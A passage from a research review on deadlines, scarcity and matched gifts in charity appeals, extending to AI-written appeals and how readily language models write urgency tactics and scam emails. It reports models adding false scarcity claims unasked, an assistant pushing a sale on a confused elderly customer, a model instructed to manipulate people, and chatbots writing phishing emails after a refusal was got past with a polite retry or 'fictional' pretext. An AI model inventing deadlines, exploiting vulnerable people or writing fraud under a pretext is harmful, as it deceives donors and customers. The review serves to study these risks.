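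The Danish experiment had no group without a deadline. Damgaard and Gravert treated a 34-day deadline as equivalent to none, partly because 97% of donors in Huck and Rasul's opera campaign gave within four weeks. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, tested that assumption and found it wrong, at least for their own task. In 2014 they wrote to 3,276 people chosen at random from New Zealand's electoral roll, offering to donate $10 to World Vision or the Salvation Army for each person who completed a five-minute online survey. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third about a month, and the rest gave no deadline.

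| Deadline | Responses in the first three days | All responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 34 | 70 | 6.6% |
| One month | 21 | 59 | 5.5% |
| None | 41 | 89 | 8.3% |

Knowles and colleagues report that each group differed significantly from the others. Their regression adjusts for differences between mailings, but they sent only three, which is too few to make that adjustment reliable. A simple comparison of the percentages supports only the conclusion that the group with no deadline did better than the group with a one-month deadline. The other two differences could be due to chance.

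The group with no deadline sent 30 more responses than the one-month group, and 20 of the extra responses came in the first three days. People with a month to respond seem to have put the letter aside, and few came back to it. The researchers received almost no responses from them between days 14 and 27, then a small rush at the end. Blacher, writing for the charity news site Third Sector, quotes Servátka's explanation that a long deadline "implies to people that the task isn't urgent". He infers that people took the lack of a deadline to mean that the request was urgent. Another possibility is that a month made the survey look like a chore, although the letter said it would take about five minutes. Zhu, Bagchi and Hock (2019) found in *The Mere Deadline Effect* that people with a longer deadline think a task is harder.

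People given a one-week deadline and people given no deadline responded at about the same rate for the first ten days. After that, the one-week group nearly stopped responding, while the no-deadline group sent roughly one more response a day until day 30. The one-week deadline may therefore have kept some willing people from responding without making anyone else respond sooner.

The survey took five minutes and earned $10 in every group, so some people who ignored the one-month letter would probably have helped if it had set no date. This supports the premise of the procrastination argument, that willing people put things off and then never do them. It gives much less support to the proposed remedy, because a letter with no deadline did at least as well as one with a short deadline. People were also giving time instead of money, and a donor may have better reasons to hesitate over £40 than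 over a short survey.

Other experiments that Knowles and colleagues review show that leaving out a deadline doesn't always help. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. Perhaps people take a request for help with no deadline as urgent, but think an offer of payment with no deadline can wait. Seeing the New Zealand letter on the kitchen table may also have reminded people to respond.

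The best evidence for forgetting comes from an experiment by Taubinsky, also in their review. He invited people to take a survey that they could not start until the next day. With a two-day deadline, 59% completed it, compared with 42% with a 21-day deadline. Reminders raised these rates to 74% and 73%. Forgetting can therefore explain almost all of the difference between the two deadlines. A charity that wants to help forgetful supporters could send them a reminder without changing the deadline.

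Just telling people to hurry seems to have little effect. Karlan, List and Shafir added the line "now is the time to give" to some of their letters, and it didn't increase donations.

### When urgency leads to a worse choice

Across five experiments in *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018), people were more likely to choose a task with a smaller reward when it merely seemed about to expire. The experiments were designed to remove the good reasons people often have for doing a small urgent task before a large one that can wait. The marketing newsletter Why We Buy describes one in which people chose between a task that earned three chocolates and one that earned five. In the control group, 13.3% took the smaller reward. More did so when that offer lasted only ten minutes and the better one lasted 24 hours.

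A supporter makes a similar mistake if she gives to a mediocre charity because its match ends tonight, when a better charity could use her money just as well next week. The experiments show that urgency can influence which of two options people choose, but not that it makes people give when they would rather not. Getting three chocolates instead of five is also a small loss.

Zizzo (2019) argues that time-limited offers work in shops because they stop people from comparing prices. A cautious shopper takes the offer in front of her instead of risking a worse one later. Describing a laboratory experiment he ran with Robert Sugden and Mengjie Wang, Zizzo reports that people needed time to reflect before they chose the safe deal. If panic were the cause, people should accept more often when they have less time to think, so hurry may not be why these offers work. He adds that very short limits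 may put buyers off, and warns against applying laboratory results too directly to real markets.

If Zizzo is right, a buyer can reason well and still end up worse off because the seller has taken away her chance to look elsewhere. This is a problem for the argument that all honest deadlines are defensible because they give people useful information. A supporter with 20 minutes to claim a match learns something true about the offer, but she doesn't have time to compare the hospice with three other charities.

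### Scarcity in shops

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies. On average, scarcity raised people's intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations, and time limits alone raised it by 0.34. With an effect of 0.31, a random person who saw a scarcity message would report a stronger intention than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if scarcity had no effect.

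Of the 193 results on buying intentions, 178 came from studies that used hypothetical scarcity. The other 15 had a similar average, but their margin of error runs from 0.10 to 0.61. Barton and colleagues also didn't correct for publication bias, which the Osaka researchers did for matches, so the real effects may be smaller. *A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) found a similar average of 0.28 across 335 results. It calls its outcome the "purchase decision", but this includes how desirable or valuable people found a product, as well as demand for it.

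The two reviews disagree about whether high demand ("selling fast") or limited supply ("limited edition") works better. Ladeira and colleagues found a much larger effect when a product was scarce because many people wanted it (0.55) than when the seller had restricted supply (0.19). Barton and colleagues found a smaller effect for high demand (0.28) than for restricted supply (0.39), although that difference could be chance.

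Scarcity had a larger effect on how popular (0.71) and how good (0.47) people thought a product was than on their intention to buy it. Shoppers seem to treat scarcity partly as evidence of what other people think. If so, a low-stock message can be useful to them when it is true, but misleads them about other buyers when it is invented. This supports drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable appeals at false claims.

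The results for online offers are less encouraging for sellers. *The Decline of Limited-Time Offer Effectiveness* (Ubal and Canayaz, 2023) summarises research by Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith, who found that online promotions tended to do worse with a time limit than without one. The limit made shoppers more aware that the retailer was trying to persuade them. Where time limits did help, they mostly got people to open an email or click on an advertisement, which costs nothing. According to Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will*, Mukherjee, Lee and Gershoff also found that limited-time offers can reduce sales.

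Hmurovic and colleagues found that time limits could work better when the reason for them was outside the retailer's control, such as a holiday or the customer's birthday. A charity with a real year-end deadline may benefit from this, but the finding also gives senders a motive to invent an outside reason. It suggests that an honest explanation such as "we chose this date to encourage people to give before Christmas" may be less effective.

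### A clock that didn't mean anything

*Dark Patterns at Scale* counted false countdown timers but didn't test how they affect shoppers. *The Time is Ticking* (2023) reports an experiment in which 245 people shopped in a simulated online store. Some saw no special offer, some saw a discount on one product, and some saw the discount with a false countdown timer.

More people chose the product when it had a discount, with or without the timer. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, Tiemessen (2022) suggests that the timer may have weakened the discount's appeal by making shoppers sceptical. With about 80 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

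In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants called false timers manipulative, immoral or unethical, while others said they didn't mind them. The researchers used the term "dark patterns" with participants, which may have encouraged harsh answers. No group saw an honest timer, so we can't tell whether people objected to the timer being false or to having a timer at all. Critics of pressure and critics of false claims disagree on this point.

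### Clicks, gifts and goodwill

A sender can reach different conclusions about the same tactic by measuring different things.

| Comparison | Immediate response | Total response | Distrust or annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish texts: short deadline or 34 days | Most gifts came quickly under both | No clear difference | Twice as many unsubscribed with a short deadline |
| Danish emails: reminder or none | The reminder brought a second burst | Probably higher with the reminder | More unsubscribed with the reminder |
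| New Zealand letters: no deadline or one month | Faster with no deadline | Higher with no deadline | No figure |
| Online promotions: time limit or none | Sometimes more opens and clicks with a limit | Often lower with a limit | Shoppers noticed the persuasion more |
| Simulated shop: discount with or without a false timer | No figure | No clear gain from the timer | Some called the timer manipulative |

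A fundraiser who tests two emails and keeps the one with more clicks could easily adopt a deadline that brings in no extra money. If she counts gifts over a month, she will avoid that mistake but may still miss the people who unsubscribe. Unsubscribing is also a poor measure of regret, because most people who unsubscribe didn't give. A donor who gave £200 at 11.50pm and regretted it the next morning would count as a success in the Danish data. Barton and colleagues found too few studies of regret to include it in their analysis.

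### Telling help from pressure

Taubinsky's reminders nearly removed the disadvantage of a long deadline, which is the clearest sign that forgetful people need help. The slow response to the one-month letter in New Zealand fits the same account. The chocolate experiment fits the account that appeals exploit a bias, because people gave up a better reward for no good reason. The Danish reminder fits both accounts, since the 16 people may have already meant to give, or may have decided against it and been pressured into giving.

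To separate the two, a charity would need to know what its supporters wanted before the appeal arrived. In November it could ask them how much, if anything, they would like to give by the end of the year. In December it could offer everyone the same match and randomly assign each person to one of four appeals, with or without a real deadline and with or without a reminder. In January it could ask each donor to choose either to keep the gift in place or to take the money back, with both options equally easy.

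If deadlines help forgetful people, the extra gifts should come mainly from supporters who said in November that they wanted to give. A reminder without a deadline should bring in most of the same people, and few of them should take their money back. If deadlines exploit a bias, more of the extra gifts should come from people who had planned to give nothing, a reminder alone should work much less well, and more donors should want their money back. Some people will change their minds for good reasons after learning about the charity, but that should happen in all four groups. The November question may remind people to give, so the charity should also have some supporters who aren't asked it.

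At the Danish email response rate, the charity would have to email about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in donors. Those emails would produce only about 80 to 120 gifts per group, too few for a reliable comparison of refunds. With text messages, about 2,100 people per group would be enough, but the messages would produce no more gifts, so the charity would still need a much bigger campaign to find out how many donors regretted giving.

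## Does AI writing make these appeals more effective?

In two experiments, a language model's charity posts attracted slightly more money than posts by people who weren't professional fundraisers. No published study seems to have tested whether a deadline or a match works better when a model writes it than when a person does. The closest evidence comes from tests of whole messages and from studies in which researchers told models to manipulate people on other subjects.

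### Ten cents among six charities

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked American adults to read six short social media posts, each an appeal for donations to a different cancer research charity. Participants had a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among the charities. GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, but participants didn't know this.

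The human writers in the first experiment were 16 graduate students trained in behavioural science. For the second, the researchers recruited 164 members of the public and promised $10 to the writers of the ten most successful posts.

| Human writers | Participants | Share of the bonus per AI post | Share of the bonus per human post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural science students | 658 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
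| Members of the public | 642 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

An AI post received only about 0.15 cents more than a human post in the first experiment and 0.28 cents more in the second, though neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI posts as more persuasive, by 0.25 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale.

These experiments don't show that a charity would raise more money by using a model. Each participant saw all six posts on one page and could donate from a fixed sum, so an AI post could take donations from the human post next to it. The researchers also supplied the money. Participants gave away about 81% of it in the first experiment and 71% in the second, whereas only about 2% of the people who received Karlan and List's letters gave anything.

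The gap probably depends on who the human writers are. It was wider in the second experiment, even though Caffier and colleagues reused the same AI posts. A professional fundraiser might close or reverse it.

The experiments can't show whether urgency helped. The people and the model were both told to include a clear call to donate now and to avoid false claims. Caffier and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from fundraising text which combinations of urgency, social proof and emotional stories work, but they didn't measure urgency in the posts. They found that the AI posts used longer words and more positive and moral language, and any of these differences could explain the result. Caffier and colleagues also cite studies of advice and emotional support in which people rated AI answers lower once they knew a model had written them, so labeling an appeal as AI-written might erase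 its small advantage.

### Phishing emails and the cost of writing

Fraud researchers have compared AI models with human experts at spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email tailored to its recipient. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding et al., 2023) reported that 30–44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people designed using a set of rules called the V-Triad. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked in the fully automated emails, the same as for human experts, and 56% clicked when a person helped the model. Part of the change came from a lower click rate for the human experts, so the two studies don't precisely measure how much the models improved.

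In the 2024 study, only 12% of people clicked on ordinary scam emails. Those emails came from online databases, whereas the AI system searched for information about each recipient and found accurate, useful material in 88% of cases. The difference in click rates is therefore better evidence for the value of researching the recipient than for the quality of the model's prose.

Clicking a link is much easier than giving money, and time limits in online promotions have sometimes raised clicks without raising sales. A fraudster, though, only needs the model to match an expert, because it does the work for almost nothing. The same is true of a small charity that can't afford a professional fundraiser.

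In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a test on 108 older volunteers.

### Personalised appeals

A model can rewrite an appeal for each person on a mailing list, which no fundraiser has time to do. Caffier and colleagues tested a simple form of this. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religion, then showed each person some posts written for their own group, some for a very different group and some for no particular group.

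In the first experiment, posts aimed at the reader's own group received no more than generic posts. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts aimed at the wrong group. The AI posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers in the second wrote for people like themselves, which Caffier and colleagues think explains the improvement. In both experiments, readers rated the model's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones. They rated its posts lower when the targeting was wrong, so a charity with unreliable data about its supporters may do better with one generic appeal.

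Research on other subjects is just as mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one team who found that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, and another who found that tailoring made little difference and including many facts mattered more. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, readers were less suspicious of more personalised emails, with a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails. But the emails also attempted different kinds of fraud. The emails they found most suspicious were mainly scare messages, romantic lures and offers of an exchange, which often come from strangers and so leave little room for personal detail.

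None of these studies tested personalised deadlines. A charity could use a model with access to the right data to time a "last chance" email for payday, or for late at night when a particular supporter tends to give. Susser and colleagues would call that manipulation if the charity hid it.

### Guilt and matching in human conversations

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, studied individual tactics instead of whole messages. They used a public collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings from the task to the charity Save the Children. All the persuaders were human. Three language models later sorted the persuaders' 10,600 messages into 41 tactics. An expert who checked 100 of the main model's labels agreed with 84.

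People almost never used the tactics common in fundraising emails. Urgency, scarcity and threats together made up 0.2% of the messages, with 17 uses of urgency and two of scarcity. Petrova and colleagues tested only tactics that appeared in at least 20 conversations, so they have no results for urgency or scarcity. Perhaps persuaders saw no point in a deadline when the conversation would be over in minutes.

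Guilt and reciprocity, meaning an offer to do something in return, were common enough to test.

| Tactic | Share who gave when the persuader used it | Share who gave otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 32.7% of 104 | 56.0% of 913 |
| Reciprocity | 72.2% of 72 | 52.2% of 945 |

One example of reciprocity is a personal match. "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself," a persuader wrote to someone who gave. The opening words suggest the other person had already agreed to give, or was about to. If so, the decision to give led to the offer, and the exchange isn't evidence that such offers bring in donations.

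Guilt has the opposite problem, because persuaders may turn to it when their appeal is failing. Of the people who first met guilt early in the conversation, 45.9% gave, compared with 34.3% when it first came in the middle and 15.6% when it first came late. Only the late figure was clearly below the 56.0% for conversations without guilt. This pattern is consistent with persuaders trying guilt as a last resort on people who had already decided not to give, but it doesn't rule out that guilt puts people off.

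Petrova and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for how positive and interested the other person sounded, and guilt was still associated with fewer gifts. The adjustment can't settle the question, because guilt may have made people sound less positive. For reciprocity, the gap in giving was only about 10 and 6 percentage points with the labels from the other two models, instead of 20. To measure a tactic's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign which persuaders use it.

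### Using a tactic and succeeding with it

The Google DeepMind study introduced earlier separates how often a model uses a tactic (propensity) from how much its messages change what people believe or do (efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. A third of them read cards that argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. The rest discussed the question with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

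The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging another group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second model counted the cues, but only in the conversations about public policy. At the end of those conversations, participants could give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final view, without knowing that the group was fictitious.

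| Source of the arguments | Replies with at least one cue | Participants who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Model with orders to manipulate | 30.3% | 175 of 1,193 (14.7%) |
| Model with only a goal | 8.8% | 174 of 1,192 (14.6%) |
| Cards | No figure | 147 of 1,218 (12.1%) |

The model told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other model, but the same share of people donated in both groups. With groups of this size, the extra manipulation could still have raised or lowered the donation rate by up to about three percentage points. Donation rates were higher with both models than with the cards, but that difference could also be due to chance. The model argued about a policy and the request for money came later, so the study didn't test fundraising.

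Across the three subjects, Akbulut and colleagues compared the two kinds of conversation on 12 outcomes. Telling the model to manipulate people clearly affected three outcomes, all of them beliefs about investments or supplements, and none of the six decisions to act. The links between particular cues and success were also inconsistent. People changed their minds less often when the model used fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These links have the same weakness as those in the donation conversations, because the model may have turned to fear when someone resisted.

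The paper reports no separate result for urgency, and its text and appendix tables give no rate for false urgency or scarcity, although its charts show the mix of cues. The most common cues were fear, guilt and disparaging another group. The appendix defines false urgency as pressing someone to act by "emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". This doesn't require the time limit to be false, so an honest reminder that a match closes on 31 December could count. Measuring only false claims would require a narrower definition.

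The counts are approximate. The model that did the counting was right on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of harder cases.

### A model paying a model

Replacing the donor with a second model is much cheaper. OpenAI did this in MakeMePay, a test reported in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*. One model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment. The other, GPT-4o, plays a person who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. No real money changes hands. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each con-artist model and recorded how often that model got paid and what share of the available money it took.

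GPT-4.5 received money most often, in 57% of conversations. Deep research, OpenAI's research agent, received the most money, an average of $21 per conversation, or 21% of the total. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that GPT-4.5 had come up with the strategy of asking for very little, with lines such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." As in the match experiments, which appeal is most effective depends on whether one counts donors or money.

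MakeMePay can compare models under identical conditions and identify tactics worth testing on people, but it can't predict how many people would pay. GPT-4o has no expenses and loses nothing by giving, and its caution comes from its instructions. In Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a public version for an open-source testing toolkit, the user can choose a "guarded" target told never to give money away or a "generous" one told to give it away as soon as possible. The con-artist model's score could therefore change a great deal with the target's instructions, even if its skill stayed the same.

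Using simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to models playing participants instead of real people, the share of its replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Results from one simulation may also not apply to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six models by how often they manipulated in six different settings, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055.

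OpenAI wrote in the system card that real-world persuasion also depends on how messages are personalised, distributed and repeated, and that it was reconsidering its approach. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of OpenAI's main system for tracking dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release and rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use the models.

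### An experiment on AI-written matches

To learn whether AI writing makes a match more effective, a charity would have to vary the writer and the offer separately. Suppose a donor will give one sum outright and offer a second sum as a real 1:1 match, keeping whatever isn't matched. The charity randomly assigns its supporters to four groups and sends each person one email.

| Offer | Professional fundraiser writes | Model writes |
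|---|---|---|
| The donor has given a sum outright | Group A | Group B |
| The donor will match gifts until a fixed date | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of AI writing on an appeal without a match, and comparing C with D shows its effect on an appeal with one. If 2.0% of group A and 2.2% of group B give, AI writing has added 0.2 points. If 2.2% of group C and 2.8% of group D give, it has added 0.6 points, which is 0.4 points more than it added without a match. Without groups A and B, the charity might think that all 0.6 points depended on the match, when AI writing adds 0.2 points even without one.

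Every writer should work from the same fact sheet, with the donor's name, the sum, the terms and the closing date. About 20 fundraisers should each write both versions, and the model should produce 20 drafts of each, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good email. Before the emails go out, someone at the charity should remove every claim that isn't on the fact sheet and record how many each writer added. That record would measure how often the model invents deadlines and matches, and the gifts would measure how well its honest appeals work. If the charity left the inventions in, group D might do best simply because its emails promised more.

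A stricter version would keep the rest of the email identical and have either the fundraiser or the model write only the two sentences about the donor's money. Because this design introduces the match and its deadline together, testing the deadline separately would require a second round in which everyone gets a match, but some people have three days to use it and others have a month.

The charity should count gifts, unsubscribes and refund requests for at least six months. It could also disclose the email's author to a random half of each group, to see whether any advantage for the model remains with disclosure.

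The main obstacle is the number of emails needed. If 2% of supporters normally give, the charity would need to send about 113,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a 12% rise in donors, about the size of the gap in the first ten-cent experiment. Detecting an extra effect of the same size on the match alone would take nearly half a million. A platform such as the Big Give could pool supporters from many charities, but its donors already expect a match and might respond differently from the people on a hospice's mailing list.

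## How readily do models write them for shops, charities and scammers?

Language models often add urgency and scarcity to shop pages when a user asks only for more sales, and they seldom mention that such claims need to be true. They usually refuse a user who admits to planning a fraud, but they are far more willing to help when the same work looks like ordinary selling. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often models invent deadlines or matched gifts in charity appeals.

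### Shop pages from neutral requests

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) had 20 people build web pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each person asked for a first version, then twice asked for changes to help the shop sell more of its own trainer or gain more subscribers. The requests had to be neutral, so participants couldn't name a design element such as a button, tell ChatGPT to highlight or remove anything, or use words like "force". The researchers received 50 sets of pages and dropped 30 that were incomplete, broke the rules or came from requests that weren't neutral.

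Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no deceptive designs, the researchers' term for dark patterns. Every final version contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine.

| Device | Number in the 20 final pages |
|---|---|
| Discount | 18 |
| Limited-time message | 11 |
| Low-stock message | 7 |
| High-demand message | 6 |
| Countdown timer | 2 |

None of these devices appeared in the first versions. Those involving time, stock or demand made up about a quarter of the deceptive designs in the final pages.

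ChatGPT suggested messages such as "Only a few left!" and said their purpose was to "create a fear of missing out". Krauß and colleagues found no warning about urgency or scarcity in any of the 20 conversations. ChatGPT's only caution about a possible problem was to handle a pre-ticked newsletter box carefully "to avoid negative reactions". In another conversation, it proposed loyalty points, "even if imaginary for now".

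Because the shop was imaginary, nobody can say whether its sale was about to end. But ChatGPT had no information about an end date or stock levels, so a real shop that published such a page unchanged would probably be making fabricated claims. Krauß and colleagues' average of five also includes placing the shop's own trainer first on the page and making it stand out visually, which someone who objects only to false claims would allow.

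Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages, and only a few objected to things like invented reviews or "unneeded urgency". One approved of the page as long as the shop honoured its advertised prices and discounts. Seventeen also thought that the person who wrote the prompts should answer for any harm the page caused, even though that person had never asked for a deadline and may not have noticed that the page had one.

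The researchers then gave five participants' requests to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pages contained 22 deceptive designs and Gemini 1.5 Flash's contained five, compared with 30 in the ChatGPT originals. Claude used five limited-time messages, more than ChatGPT's three. Gemini's total is low partly because it sometimes described changes without making them. Its written suggestions also included urgency and scarcity.

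### What a sales goal adds

Everyone in that experiment asked for more sales or subscribers, so it can't show how much the goal mattered. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the goal in *Deception at Scale*, where they asked four models to write 15 parts of a shopping site, from search panels to banners advertising deals. Some instructions listed business aims such as maximising sales and keeping visitors on the site, others listed principles of usable design, and the rest gave no aims. Interaction designers checked all 1,080 results by hand.

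| Aims in the instructions | Results with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Business | 68.3% |
| None | 52.5% |
| Usable design | 46.7% |

The business aims clearly raised the rate, but the difference between the other two groups could be due to chance. Overall rates ranged from 46% for DeepSeek-V3 to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 72 deal banners contained a deceptive design, compared with about one in 18 search panels.

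The rate was above 50% even with no sales goal, but much of that comes from the broad definition of a deceptive design. The designers counted sign-up forms without a privacy notice, and bright buttons when the model's explanation showed that the colour was meant to push people to act. In one explanation, the model wrote that red would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". Colours of this kind accounted for 226 of roughly 1,060 deceptive designs. The category covering written urgency, scarcity and guilt accounted for 149, and about a third of those were warnings about what customers would lose by cancelling a membership.

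Chen and colleagues compared their results with the shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, where this category made up 91% of the dark patterns. They concluded that models rely more on visual tricks than human designers do. The comparison is unreliable because the earlier study searched for text and left out colours and layouts. Chen and colleagues also asked the models for pieces of a site instead of whole pages, and for code without JavaScript, which normally runs a countdown clock. The models therefore had less opportunity to use the devices that human-run shops use most.

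In a second study, the researchers tried to lower the rate with different instructions. Telling two models to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs lowered it from 54% to 49%. Giving them a list of human values, which included helping users "feel calm and in control", lowered it to 39%. The differences among the instructions weren't statistically significant, and all of the improvement with the list came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose count fell from 22 to 11 out of 36. DeepSeek-V3 produced 17 out of 36 with or without the list. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

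Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and neither tested the popular tools that build whole websites for people who can't program. Lin plans to test 600 designs from such tools, but the June 2026 proposal, *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, reports no results. Software would flag phrases such as "offer expires" and people would then review the pages. This could show how often the tools add urgency unasked. To measure how often that urgency is false, the researchers would also have to tell each tool when a sale ends and how much stock is left.

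Newer models have followed sales instructions at a vulnerable customer's expense. Aithos Research Foundation's *Aithos LARA* (2026) describes a test of twelve models as workplace assistants in more than 3,000 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the company told the assistant to sell a premium package, and an elderly customer then got in touch, confused by a routine notification. The assistants were warm towards her and suggested that she speak to her daughter, but every model also tried to sell her the package in every run.

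The foundation considers this a breach of the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. Three AI judges reached that verdict, with some expert review, and a court might disagree because the ban requires actual or likely significant harm. The foundation built its scenarios so that a model had to break the law to complete its task, so the results don't show how often models exploit customers in everyday work. They suggest that a model can sound considerate and still follow a sales instruction it should have ignored.

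### The missing test of charity appeals

No published study seems to measure how often a model invents a matched gift when someone, such as the hospice's treasurer, asks it to tidy up a Christmas appeal. Caffier and colleagues measured how persuasive their AI-written charity posts were and how much money the posts attracted, but they had told the model to avoid false claims. The shop studies suggest that a model is likely to invent claims when a user stresses results. That evidence is indirect, because a charity's request may contain more facts than a request to sell more shoes, and models may treat donors differently from shoppers.

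*DecepEval* (2026) uses a method that would suit this question. It has 1,532 tasks in 28 professional settings. Each task includes the facts, which helps to separate deception from a mistake. Each also comes in a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. These additions made deception more common across nine leading models, even in those that rarely deceived without them.

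A researcher could do the same for fundraising with four short briefs:

- The charity has no large donor. Any match in the draft is invented.
- A donor has given £50,000 outright. A draft that says gifts will be doubled has turned seed money into a match.
- A donor will match gifts up to £50,000, with no end date. Any deadline for the match is invented.
- The same match ends on 31 December. A draft without the date leaves out something supporters need to know.

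Half the requests would add that the charity is badly behind its target. If a model invented nothing in 200 drafts of each version, its true rate of invention for each would probably be below 1.5%. The test would need someone to compare each draft with its brief, but it wouldn't need donors.

### A fake charity and an invented deadline

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes how reporters tested in 2025 whether chatbots would help with a simulated fraud against older people. When a reporter asked for a phishing email, xAI's chatbot Grok wrote one from an invented charity called the Silver Hearts Foundation. Without prompting, Grok also suggested a more urgent version that began "Don't wait!" and told readers to click "before it's too late". It warned the reporter not to use the email in the real world.

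Other scam messages from the test also contained false deadlines. ChatGPT wrote a fake tax demand that threatened legal proceedings unless the reader paid within 48 hours. Another email by Grok asked for bank details within 24 hours. A longer version of the story in the trade publication Carrier Management describes a DeepSeek email that demanded $499 within 24 hours to restore social security benefits, and a Gemini email about a "limited-time" energy discount. The reporters chose these messages as examples and didn't count how many of the scam emails used a deadline.

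Apart from Grok, the chatbots mostly refused requests that were clearly meant to defraud older people. But all of them wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. A request refused in one session could also succeed in another a few minutes later.

In one exchange, ChatGPT first refused to write emails that would trick older people into donating to a fake charity, saying this could cause real harm. When the reporter politely asked again, it wrote three "ethical, persuasive fundraising" emails for a "fictional" non-profit, with places for links. Such requests are difficult for developers because a real charity in its first year might want much the same text. ChatGPT had good reason to suspect this user, but it would have no such reason if a fraudster opened a new session and asked for a fundraising email.

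Dave Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that models' defences often reject legitimate requests and accept illegitimate ones. Reuters tested only whether models accepted illegitimate requests. A model that refused every appeal with a deadline would do well in such a test, even though it would be useless to a hospice writing an appeal with a December deadline.

### Twelve clicks

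Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, to send some of the emails to 108 older volunteers. Heiding and Simon Lermen describe the test in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, which led to a page explaining the study.

Reuters compares this with data from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send their employees simulated scam emails. About 5.8% of those emails succeeded. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11% is a share of people and the 5.8% is a share of emails. The researchers sent 268 emails and got 12 clicks, a rate of 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's. The groups also differed in that the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The reporters had also picked the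 nine most convincing emails from several dozen.

Because the test had only 108 volunteers, the true share of such people who would click could be from about 6% to 18%. No group received human-written emails, so the test shows that AI-written scams can fool some older people but not that they work better than other scams. It can't rank the chatbots either, because Meta AI's emails drew eight of the clicks but also made up about a third of the emails, and no two chatbots wrote the same set of messages.

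One of the successful emails promoted an invented charity event that offered older people a free coffee, and had nothing urgent in it. Meta AI wrote it after the researchers asked for understated language and a calm invitation to click.

For the same paper, Heiding and Lermen sent each of six models 40 requests, ranging from open demands for a scam to requests that used a pretext or mentioned no crime. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least seven of the ten requests in one or more categories. One kind of request was for a message in which a grandchild urgently asks a grandparent for money. Someone who really needs the money could make the same request, so counting every such message as a failure makes models look more dangerous than they are, although a scammer could also use the message.

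### A scam without urgency

Most of these tests ended when the model produced a message. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) also had models carry out the conversation. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, based the test on a common fraud in which a seller offers something for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers.

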